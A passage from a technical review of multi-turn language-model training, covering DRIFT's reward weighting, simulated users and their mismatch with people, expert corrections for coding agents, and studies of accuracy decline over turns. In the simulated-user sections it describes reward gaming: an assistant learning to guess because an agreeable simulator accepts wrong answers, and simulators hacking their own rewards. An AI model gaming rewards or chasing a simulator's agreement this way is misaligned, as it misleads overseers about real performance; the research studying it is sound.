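DRIFT's weighted loss minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$, while reinforcement learning minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$. Mu and colleagues describe the two as equivalent, and they do have the same solution if the model can represent $p^*$ exactly. If it can't, their solutions may differ, though the difference between the divergences shrinks quickly as the model approaches $p^*$.

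A correct answer at attempt $h$ earns $0.9^{h-1}$, minus a penalty for repeated answers, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The next table shows the weights for an invented problem with no repeated answers.

| Outcome | Conversations | $R$ | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at the first attempt | 8 | 1 | 1.69 |
| Right at the second attempt | 4 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Wrong five times | 4 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Failures receive almost no weight, and corrected answers receive 16% of the total. With $\beta = 0.01$, almost all the weight would go to the first attempts, and the model would get almost no practice at correcting itself. Mu and colleagues found that $\beta = 0.1$ worked better than smaller or larger values.

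In practice, DRIFT trains on only the last reply of each conversation. The earlier replies are all wrong, since the conversation stops at the first right answer, and giving them the same weight reduced accuracy in a test. The weights for each problem average 1 even when all 16 conversations fail, so the model learns to imitate wrong answers on those problems, which made up 5.8% of the total.

### Scores and cost

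All the training used mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over three mathematics tests and three general ones. UFO is an online reinforcement learning method that generates new conversations throughout training, and STaR fine-tunes on successful second attempts.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
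| No training | 46.4 | 48.1 | 64.8 |
| Same conversations, equal weights | 54.9 | 50.0 | 65.6 |
| STaR, two attempts | 55.1 | 52.5 | – |
| SCoRe, two attempts | 57.4 | 52.9 | – |
| UFO, five attempts | 60.2 | 56.1 | 67.9 |
| DRIFT, five attempts | 60.5 | 55.6 | 68.3 |

DRIFT and UFO are tied. For the smallest model, the limited number of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.7 points. A tie is still a good result for DRIFT, because it used much less computing time. Over 200 updates on four GPUs, DRIFT's total computing time, including the initial conversations, rose only slightly as the number of attempts increased, while UFO's rose steeply.

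DRIFT outperforms equal weights, but the gain is hard to interpret because equal weighting also trains the model to imitate the final answers of failed conversations, which made up about a quarter of the data. Discarding the failures might achieve much of the same gain, but none of the baselines does this for conversations with five attempts.

Some of the improvement on general questions may also come from models changing their answers more often. GPQA, a science test, has four options per question, so a model with five attempts can score 100% by never repeating an answer. The smallest model made its largest gain there, from 47.9% to 72.7%. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems where elimination doesn't help, the same model rose from 38.3% to 55.9%.

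### The price of weighting

Weighting lets old data represent a new distribution, but a few conversations may then count for most of the total. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

for $n$ conversations whose weights average 1. Ten thousand weighted conversations with a mean squared weight of 4 are about as informative as 2,500 unweighted ones.

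The usual weight for a new policy is the density ratio of the whole conversation, which is the product of the ratios at each turn. Suppose the data-collecting policy gave brief and detailed replies equally often, and the new policy is brief 75% of the time. A brief reply then has a weight of 1.5 and a detailed one 0.5, so the mean squared weight is 1.25 per turn. If the choices at different turns are independent, the mean squares multiply. The effective sample size falls by a factor of 3.1 over five turns and 9.3 over ten, so 10,000 conversations count as about 3,300 and 1,100 respectively. Over fifty turns, they count as less than one. The mean squared weight of the whole conversation equals the average density ratio $C^\pi$ in the coverage theorems.

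DRIFT's weights depend only on the final reward, so the effective sample size depends on how often conversations succeed. If a share $p$ of $n$ conversations succeeds equally well and the failures get almost no weight, each success has a weight of $1/p$ and the effective sample size is $pn$. If one bad reply ruins a conversation and each reply is good 80% of the time, the share of successes after $H$ turns is $0.8^H$, so the effective sample size again shrinks by a factor of 1.25 per turn. In DRIFT's own tests, extra turns make success more likely because they give the model another chance, so the tests don't show how well the method would work where mistakes accumulate.

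Unpredictable users cause a different problem, because a high final reward may be due to luck. In the earlier example, asking a question always scored 0.6, while guessing scored 0.7 with a 60% chance and 0.1 otherwise, averaging 0.46. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ is 403 for asking and 659 for guessing. If the starting model did both equally often, DRIFT's weights would train it to guess 62% of the time. An update based on Q-values with the same $\beta$ would reduce guessing to 20%. Mu and colleagues restrict their method to fixed feedback and leave unpredictable users to future work.

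Reweighting cannot add histories that were never recorded. If a misunderstanding occurs in one conversation out of 2,000, a set of 1,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. The effective sample size does not reveal this gap, because it is calculated only from the recorded conversations.

### Compared with REFUEL

The methods differ in what they fit and in how long they use the same conversations.

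| | REFUEL | IterPO | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training fits | the policy, to the difference between two final rewards | a Q-function, to final rewards; then the policy, to the Q-function's scores | the policy, to the last replies of weighted conversations |
| Who wrote the histories | the model at the start of each round | the model at the start of each round | the original model |
| Who wrote the trained replies | the model at the start of each round | the model during the update | the original model |
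| What it needs from the user | two continuations from the same history | one ordinary conversation | fixed feedback |
| Source of the reward | a reward model for whole conversations | recorded outcomes | an automatic checker |

For a business with real customers, IterPO is the most practical of the three, since it needs neither a simulated user nor a second continuation. But it depends on a Q-function that may be wrong about replies nobody has tried. Gao and colleagues' method avoids that risk but needs many more conversations. DRIFT is the simplest to run, but its histories are on-policy only for the first update.

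Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Mu and colleagues compared their method with REFUEL. The most direct evidence on whether fresh conversations help is a small experiment with DRIFT on the 3-billion-parameter model. Collecting new conversations halfway through the 200 updates raised the average score from 60.5% to 61.2%, a difference well within the noise. Using DRIFT for the first 100 updates and UFO for the rest did better, scoring 2.3 points above UFO alone. Starting with equally weighted fine-tuning instead of DRIFT did not improve on UFO alone.

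## Simulated users: removing one shift and adding another

To train a model on its own conversations, developers usually have another language model play the user, as in REFUEL. Wang and colleagues point out that this replaces one mismatch with another. The assistant now trains on its own replies, but the simulated user may write messages that no person would, a mismatch they call simulator-induced shift. In May 2026 they bounded the effect of both mismatches and tested a remedy, which is to fine-tune the simulator on examples of user behavior before the assistant trains with it.

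### Two bounds with the same weights

Both bounds use the $\ell_1$ distance between probability distributions, $\|P-Q\|_1=\sum_o|P(o)-Q(o)|$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. Number the turns from $i=0$ to $H-1$, let each turn earn a reward of at most $r_{\max}$ in size, and write $V(\pi)$ for the expected total reward. At turn $i$, the trained policy $\pi$ deviates from the data-collecting policy $\mu$ by

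$$\varepsilon_i = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_i^{\mu}}\big\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\mu(\cdot\mid s)\big\|_1$$

Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance between the two policies' distributions of histories at turn $i$. It starts at 0 and grows only through the assistant's replies, since the same users respond to both policies. So $\Delta_{i+1}\le\Delta_i+\varepsilon_i$, and therefore $\Delta_i$ is at most the sum of the earlier deviations $\varepsilon_j$, $j<i$.

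The expected rewards at turn $i$ differ by at most $r_{\max}(\Delta_i+\varepsilon_i)$. Adding up the turns gives

$$|V(\pi)-V(\mu)| \;\le\; r_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

A deviation at turn $i$ counts $H-i$ times, once for each turn whose reward it can affect. If the deviation is $\varepsilon$ at every turn, the bound is $r_{\max}\,\varepsilon H(H+1)/2$, which is of order $H^2$. For the seven-turn conversations that Wang and colleagues used, the counts add up to 28. If the deviation is 0.1 and the reward is at most one point per turn, the two policies can differ by up to 2.8 points.

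The other bound compares one policy's results with two kinds of user. Let $\delta_i$ be the distance between the real and the simulated user's next message, averaged over the conversations that the policy has with real users. The same argument, with $\delta_i$ in place of $\varepsilon_i$, gives

$$|V_{\text{real}}(\pi)-V_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \;\le\; r_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

A simulator that is slightly wrong at every turn can therefore misjudge a policy by an amount of order $H^2$.

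The quadratic growth requires a reward at every turn, as does the $H^2\epsilon$ bound in imitation learning. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues gave a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end, so every weight is 1 and the growth is linear.

### Change is not the same as error

In the first bound, $\varepsilon_i$ measures how much the policy has changed, and the left side is an absolute difference, which includes improvement. The bound would be zero for a model that training left unchanged. It therefore does not by itself show that errors compound quadratically when a model trains on recorded histories, as Wang and colleagues take it to.

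In the earlier example, the share of brief replies rises from 40% to 60%, a deviation of 0.4 at every turn. If users give one point for each brief reply and none for a detailed one, the reward over seven turns rises from 2.8 points to 4.2. The bound allows a change of 11.2 points in either direction, which is more than the seven points available. If users preferred detailed replies, the bound would be the same, but the model would have become worse. Differences in wording also count towards the deviation, so a policy that starts every reply with "Sure" and one that never does are at the maximum distance of 2, even if their replies are equally useful.

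The inequality for $\Delta_i$ does support a narrower claim. Let $V_{\text{rec}}(\pi)$ be the reward that the trained model's replies earn on recorded histories, added up over the turns. Then

$$|V(\pi)-V_{\text{rec}}(\pi)| \;\le\; r_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-1-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

This puts an upper limit on the gap $G_h$ summed over turns, which is how far a good score on the data can mislead. The actual value can be lower. In the example with brief replies, the score does not mislead at all, because users judge each reply without regard to what came before.

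The absolute value is appropriate in the simulator bound because scoring a policy too low is as wrong as scoring it too high. But $\delta_i$ depends on the policy. The best policy in simulation is guaranteed to be nearly the best with people only if the simulator is accurate for both that policy and the one that is actually best with people, and the two errors add up. Checking the simulator against people's conversations with last year's assistant doesn't test its accuracy for either policy.

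### Editing and mathematics with four kinds of training

In the experiments, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, learned two tasks. In one, it helped a user revise a document, and the reward was BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the final document shares with a reference version. In the other, it worked through a hard mathematics problem with a user, and a judge model compared its final answer with the correct one. Training used GRPO, with 32 conversations per prompt.

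The uncalibrated simulator was Qwen2.5-7B instructed to act as a user. Wang and colleagues calibrated it by fine-tuning it on user messages from 1,860 mathematics conversations and 16,028 editing conversations. The table gives averages over three runs on 200 test items per task.

| Training | User in training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.2 | 82.3 |
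| Offline DPO | recorded | 33.1 | 82.3 |
| Static histories | recorded | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Interactive, uncalibrated | Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1 | 89.3 |
| Interactive, calibrated | fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 34.6 | 91.5 |

The results don't fully support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that interactive training consistently beats static training. In mathematics, interactive training scored 4.3 points higher than static training even with the uncalibrated simulator, a difference of about twice the standard error implied by the spread between runs. In editing, training with the uncalibrated simulator left the model 7.7 points below static training and 6.1 points below where it started, and both differences were far larger than the noise. Averaged over the two tasks, static training did better than interactive training with the uncalibrated simulator.

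Calibration repaired the damage in editing, but only to 0.8 points above static training, which is within the noise. In mathematics, calibration added a further 2.2 points, about one standard error. The best-supported result is that calibrated interactive training beat static training by 6.5 points in mathematics. Some of that gain may come from rewarding every reply for the final outcome, which also helped in the REFUEL experiments, rather than from the change in histories.

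Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, played the user in all of the calibration conversations, so none of the calibration data came from people. The same model played the user in the test and judged the mathematics answers. Wang and colleagues describe the test as independent of the training simulator. This is true of the uncalibrated simulator, but calibration trained the simulator to imitate the test user. The large gain in editing therefore shows that training with a user like the one in the test helps, but it can't show that the calibrated simulator was closer to a human being.

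The published examples also give little evidence that the model learned to recover from its mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined 29 problems that the untrained model failed and the calibrated model solved. They attribute 62% of these successes to solving the problem directly, 24% to reading the expression correctly the first time, and 14% to a better algebraic strategy. In one case, the untrained model misread a nested square root and repeated the error through several corrections from the user. The calibrated model read it correctly at once, so the conversation never reached a point where it needed to recover.

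### How an agreeable user rewards wrong answers

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse in editing to two behaviors of uncalibrated simulators. The simulators tend to agree with whatever the assistant proposes (sycophancy), and they leak the reference answer, which is in their instructions to keep them on topic. Wang and colleagues don't report how often either happens, so this explanation is still a guess.

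In these experiments, the reward depended on the final answer or document, so the model earned nothing directly from the simulated user's agreement. Agreement could still do harm, because a user who accepts a wrong answer ends the conversation and the model gets no practice at correcting it. It is more damaging if the simulator gives away the solution when the assistant asks what it thinks, because the model can then earn the full reward by asking and repeating the answer.

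When the reward depends on the user's satisfaction, agreement pays directly. Suppose that an assistant can ask a clarifying question, after which 80% of users end up satisfied, or guess what the user wants. Half its guesses are right, and everyone is satisfied with a right guess. Real users accept a wrong guess 20% of the time, while the simulator accepts it 80% of the time. Guessing then satisfies

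$$0.5+0.5\times0.2=60\%$$

of real users but

$$0.5+0.5\times0.8=90\%$$

of simulated ones. Training with the simulator makes the model guess more, and its measured satisfaction rises from 80% to 90% while the true figure falls to 60%. More on-policy conversations with the same simulator would only strengthen the habit.

*ARGUS* (2026) found that ordinary user simulators broke their own rules in 48% to 61% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, often by revealing key information too early or giving in when the agent struggled. A more tightly controlled simulator reduced the share to 34%.

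*LOGIGEN* (2026) observed the effect on training by running one simulator model at two temperatures. A higher temperature makes the simulated user's messages more varied. At the lower temperature, the training reward rose faster and higher, but the agents performed worse with other simulators, which did not happen at the higher temperature. A rising reward in simulation is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the developer also changes the simulated user.

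### How far simulated users are from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of simulated and human users. The study used τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline and retail customers and a program checks the resulting database. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators interacted with the same agent on the same 165 tasks.

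The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators differed from people in ways that made the agent's work easier. They supplied more details at once, and when something went wrong they tended to change their approach politely, whereas people complained. With GPT-4o as the user, 49% of messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, a controlled comparison from 2025, had also found systematic differences between simulators and people, along with some similarities.

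Zhou and colleagues combine behavior, task outcomes and ratings into an index of how closely simulators resemble human users. People compared with other people score 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Qwen3-235B, which supplied Wang and colleagues' calibration data, scored 71.1, and Qwen2.5-7B, which they calibrated, scored 69.5. On reactions to errors, Qwen3-235B scored 56.3 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.8. These scores come from customer service and may not carry over to editing or mathematics. Still, they are no evidence that imitating Qwen3-235B makes a simulator much more like a person, especially in how it reacts to the assistant's mistakes.

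*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap on τ-bench, where the agent's success rate was 63.6% with human users and 82% to 84% with users simulated by three frontier models. The comparison may be unfair, because the agent was GPT-5.5, while Zhou and colleagues obtained the identical human figure with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap reflects a better agent.

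Simulated users can be too difficult as well as too easy. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) tested 18 retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. Chance explains part of the first difference, because the simulated rates are based on five attempts per task. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five about a third of the time.

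The error also varied between groups. Among American participants, the average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An assistant trained with one such simulator will adapt more to some people's way of talking than to others'.

Better prompts do not reliably fix these problems. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, some features became more human-like, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message, while real ones wrote 12.8. A classifier could still easily tell the two apart after several changes to the prompt, and only changing the model's weights closed the gap.

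Making the simulated user realistic would not make the reward realistic. In τ-bench conversations with human participants, the participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check failed, and a failure or only a partial success in a third of those it passed.

### Calibrating on human conversations

The usual way to calibrate a simulator is to fine-tune it on real users' messages, often from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label users' reactions in WildChat. Users criticized about 14% of the replies and praised just over 1%, so a simulator that often thanks the assistant gives it unrealistic histories.

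Naous and colleagues then tested how well simulators criticize replies at the same points as real users, using a score that accounts for both missed and false criticisms. Fine-tuning raised the score from 57 to 72 for a 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 72 to 74 for a 27-billion-parameter model. At both sizes, it brought the simulators' wording much closer to that of real users.

The drawback of copying recorded messages is that many other messages would have been natural at the same point. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a simulator when a judge model can't distinguish its message from the real user's. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses a trained classifier for the same purpose and adds rewards for pursuing the task and ending the conversation at the right time. It warns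 that a simulator can exploit the reward for covering the task, so reward hacking can move from the assistant to the simulated user.

Phan and colleagues trained their simulator on human conversations, on people's own reports of why they wrote each message, and on 13 difficult habits such as shifting requirements or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 points across nine unfamiliar simulators, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator, and they scored higher with all nine. No people took part in this test.

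### Does calibration help with real people?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran the most informative experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant several times, changing only the simulator. All the simulators in the main comparison started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Some were instructed to play a role, and one was fine-tuned on WildChat users. For comparison, they trained an assistant without a simulator by having it write new replies to recorded WildChat histories.

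The table compares each trained assistant with the untrained one. WildBench is a set of real requests, each with a checklist. The model writes only the last reply of a recorded conversation. In the human study, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing with two assistants at once.

| Training | Checklist items met, WildBench | Win rate, WildBench | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
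| Role-playing user, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing user, real openings, varied personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | – |
| User fine-tuned on WildChat | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Recorded histories, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% | – |

In tests with people, training with the basic role-playing user produced no measurable gain, even though it had raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Training with the fine-tuned user produced a clear gain, with a 95% interval from 54.3% to 61.8%. In a direct comparison, participants preferred this assistant to the other 57.3% of the time. Using a larger model for the simulated user helped significantly only when that user was fine-tuned.

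The last row matters most for choosing between the two kinds of shift. On WildBench, training on recorded histories beat training with every role-playing simulator and tied with training on the fine-tuned one. Replacing recorded histories with fresh ones therefore did more harm than good when the simulated user was unrealistic. Suh and colleagues note that WildBench favors this static method because it too uses recorded histories and scores a single reply. In full conversations with five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator led the static one by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The human study did not include the static assistant, so it does not show whether people would notice the difference.

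The human study also avoided part of the problem, because participants chose the better reply at every turn and both assistants continued from it. Each assistant's history therefore contained some of its competitor's replies and few of its own worst ones.

Simulated conversations showed a pattern that the theory predicts. The assistant trained with a role-playing user (with real openings) fell further behind in longer conversations when it was tested with the fine-tuned user. When it was tested with a role-playing user, the gap stayed about the same at every length. Suh and colleagues compare the widening gap to compounding error. The evidence is only suggestive, because the user decides when to stop, so long conversations may be the ones with harder requests or less satisfied users.

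A simulator calibrated to one kind of conversation may not transfer to another. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat users, and it scored 62.0 on their customer-service index, below most of the general models. It gave far more identifying details per message than people did and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

Even a well-calibrated simulator faces its own covariate shift. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it has to respond to an assistant that keeps changing during training. Once the assistant's replies differ enough from those the simulator was trained on, the simulated user may become unrealistic, and the assistant may learn to exploit this. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from real ones and continuing them for only a few turns, so that the simulator's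 errors build up less. But the assistant would then have less chance to learn that a clarifying question improves the conversation several turns later. Suh and colleagues also suggest letting people talk to the new assistant from time to time and retraining the simulator on those conversations. This is DAgger with the simulator as the learner and real users as the experts, and it brings back some of the human data collection that simulation was meant to replace.

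## Measurements of drift and of decline over turns

Researchers have directly measured how far coding agents' histories drift from the training data over tasks that run for dozens of turns. With chat models, they have mostly measured falling scores, which can have several causes besides drift.

### How far a coding agent's histories drift

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, studied agents that fix software bugs. Each agent reads files, edits them and runs tests for up to 80 turns, with every command and its output added to the history. The expert was Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The students were open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, already trained on about 5,000 of the expert's recorded runs.

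Each model produced 50 runs on ten randomly chosen problems. At every turn, an embedding model turned the whole history into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. Lauffer and colleagues drew groups of ten histories, fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each group, and computed the Fréchet distance between the student's distribution and the expert's:

$$\|m_S-m_E\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\Big)$$

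Here $m_S$ and $m_E$ are the means, $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_E$ are matrices that describe the spread, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When each history is represented by one number, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, means of 3 and 1 with standard deviations of 2 and 1 give a distance of $4+1=5$.

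The distance between the expert's runs and those of the students trained to imitate it dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising steadily. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very low, so sampling noise can't explain the rise.

This is good evidence that histories diverge, but it doesn't show that mistakes cause more mistakes. The distance is the squared gap between the means, so a steady drift of 0.1 per turn would produce a distance of 1 after 10 turns and 9 after 30, even if the error rate stayed the same. The late turns also include only runs that haven't finished. Among the failures of a similar 32-billion-parameter student, 21% ended without a submitted repair, and a judge model attributed more than half of those to repetitive loops. Some of the late distance may come from looping runs. An embedding also reflects any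 difference in text, including harmless differences in style, so the distance can't replace a measurement of the error gap $G_h$.

### Letting the expert take over

The proposed remedy, on-policy expert corrections, adapts DAgger to language models:

1. The student starts work on a problem.
2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the expert takes over. It receives the history in its own usual format, with no hint that another model wrote the earlier steps.
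3. The expert finishes the task, and unit tests check the result. Only successful runs go into the training data.
4. The student trains on the expert's steps. Its own steps remain in the history as context but don't count in the loss.

In DAgger the expert labels single steps, which unit tests can't check. Here the expert completes the task, so the tests can filter the data. But only the expert's first step then follows a history written entirely by the student, and DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

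On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, the corrections raised the share of problems solved by a relative 14% for the 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for the larger one, compared with imitating complete expert runs. The larger student solved 39.0% after training on equal numbers of corrections and complete expert runs, and 34.4% after training on about as many complete expert runs alone. That difference is 23 problems, or about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

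This comparison isolates the effect of the history better than most comparisons on chat models. The expert wrote the trained steps in both cases, and the software environment responds the same way in training and testing, so no simulated user complicates the result. A further test fits the argument less well. If practice on the student's own histories helps, corrections should help more when the expert takes over later. Training on runs with a takeover at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 led to scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, respectively. The scores follow the predicted order, but the first and last differ by only eight problems, and the student had scored 31.2% before any of this training.

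Lauffer and colleagues also trained students on their own full runs, keeping only runs that passed the tests and removing those with obvious loops. Despite this filtering, the larger student got much worse, while the smaller one hardly changed. The larger student also did worse when the loss included the student's own steps within the corrections, solving 31.8% of the problems instead of 40.0%.

A run can pass its tests despite many poor steps, and imitating that run makes all of those steps more likely. The student's history was therefore useful as context for someone else's better reply. REFUEL avoids this problem with imitation because it compares a model's own replies instead.

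The same method would work for dialogue. A chat model could talk with a user for a few turns before a stronger assistant takes over, or the stronger assistant's next reply could form a preference pair with the chat model's own. Either way, the fixed dataset would contain the chat model's histories. Someone would still have to play the user, who, unlike a folder of code, would remember a bad start. Turn counts also aren't directly comparable, because an agent's turn is often a single command, while one chat reply can run to several paragraphs and contain several mistakes.

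### Lost in conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of decline in chat models. It splits each of 600 single-message tasks, such as writing a function or solving a word problem, into parts that a simulated user reveals one at a time. In one example, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that receives the detail about melting last may already have answered three hours, when the correct answer is five.

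All 15 models did worse when the task came in parts over several turns, with an average drop of 39%. Rewording explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the same parts were listed in a single message.

Each model attempted each task ten times. Laban and colleagues measured aptitude, the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the task across turns lowered aptitude by 16% and more than doubled unreliability. One would expect this if early mistakes ruined some conversations but not others. The researchers report that models answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answers.

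Compounding error also implies that more turns should do more damage, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a smaller experiment, Laban and colleagues split 31 tasks into two to eight parts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse with two parts, and splitting the tasks further made little difference, perhaps because one premature answer does most of the harm.

Scores did not fall when models translated a document a few sentences at a time, presumably because each part can be translated without the others. When the user restated the whole task at the end of a conversation, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it reached when the task came in one message. The last message then contained all the information, so something in the preceding conversation must have lowered the score.

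### Newer models

The decline persists in models from 2026. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the same tasks and tested eight models in September, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% when the models received the whole task in one message to 55.4% when they received it in parts over several messages.

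The average hides large differences between subjects. In programming, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed at 99%. In database queries, both fell from above 94% to about 42%. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on the split database tasks, despite being very different sizes. This suggests that the split tasks themselves limit what any model can score, perhaps because their messages are ambiguous.

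Chen and colleagues also had the user propose a change and then withdraw it. This lowered accuracy by a further 8.1 points, and in 60% of the new errors, the answer contained the rejected content. But putting the same proposal and rejection in a single message with the rest of the task still lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. Models evidently treat what a user mentioned as what the user wants, even when the context contains none of their own earlier replies.

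*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original study, uses a simulated user who reveals details, revises them and switches tasks. On simple mathematics, the accuracy of the four models tested fell as the number of changes rose, with GPT-5.5 dropping from 99.0% to 80.5% after six changes. On software repair, GPT-5.5 lost 6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2. Three other models fell to zero, at least one of them because it used up its allowance of tool calls. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found a decline in question answering, both with and without retrieved documents.

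### Removing the model's own replies

If a model's earlier replies cause the decline, deleting them should help. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, removed only the assistant's replies, and had the model answer the last user message again.

| Task | Own replies kept | Own replies deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 16.8% | 54.5% |
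| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| Mathematics | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Programming | 74.4% | 79.9% |

On average, deletion recovered about half of the distance to the model's score with the full task in one message. (This is a rough figure, since the scoring procedures differed.)

The effect is much smaller in a wider range of models. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations held by five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain equal to about a seventh of the loss from splitting the tasks. Scores rose by 0.223 on tool calls but fell by 0.133 on programming, probably because earlier drafts of a program are useful. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier replies.

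On 264 conversations, the one-word replacement raised scores by 0.069, and repeating the word until it matched the original reply's length raised them by 0.068, so shorter text did not explain the gains. Li and colleagues then neutralized one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, but most individual replacements changed nothing. The effect barely depended on how far back the reply was. Some of the improvements may be luck, because a new attempt can succeed even with an unchanged history. In a check on 40 conversations with one model, however, editing still helped more than trying again.

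Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real chats in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. A judge model found that content from earlier replies had contaminated 14% of GPT-5.2's responses, for instance when a setting from one program turned up in another where it didn't belong. After they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length, the judge found no contamination in the 96 cases they retested. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model can hardly carry over an error that is no longer in the transcript. They also found that 36% of follow-up messages could be answered without the history. Real conversations may therefore give mistakes fewer chances to spread than tasks that researchers have split across turns.

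### Training with the earlier replies hidden

Zheng and colleagues built a training method, MAIGO, on their replay result. The model first converses with a simulated user, so all the training histories are its own. A reference copy, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the model's recent ones, then evaluates the same reply but sees only the user's messages. For a reply $y_h$ of $m$ tokens in the middle of a conversation, the loss is

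$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{JS}\Big(\pi_{\text{copy}}(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_h,\,y_{h,<i}),\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_h,\,y_{h,<i})\Big)$$

where $y_{h,<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $i$ and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Suppose that the model assumed early on that no snowballs melt and now repeats this. The copy never saw the assumption and gives the repetition a low probability, so training makes it less likely. For the last reply, the copy also sees the complete task restated. The method needs no rewards, but it does need tasks that exist in both complete and split form.

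MAIGO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on tasks split across turns from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its accuracy on complete tasks hardly changed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers reached 55.2% on the split tasks. Without the loss on middle replies, MAIGO still reached 61.6%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from training the final answer.

The result shows that a model can learn to rely less on its own earlier replies. It is only indirect evidence of covariate shift, because MAIGO changes both the training target and the histories. No run applied the same loss to another model's conversations, which would have shown how much the model's own histories mattered.

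### Offline histories that were good enough

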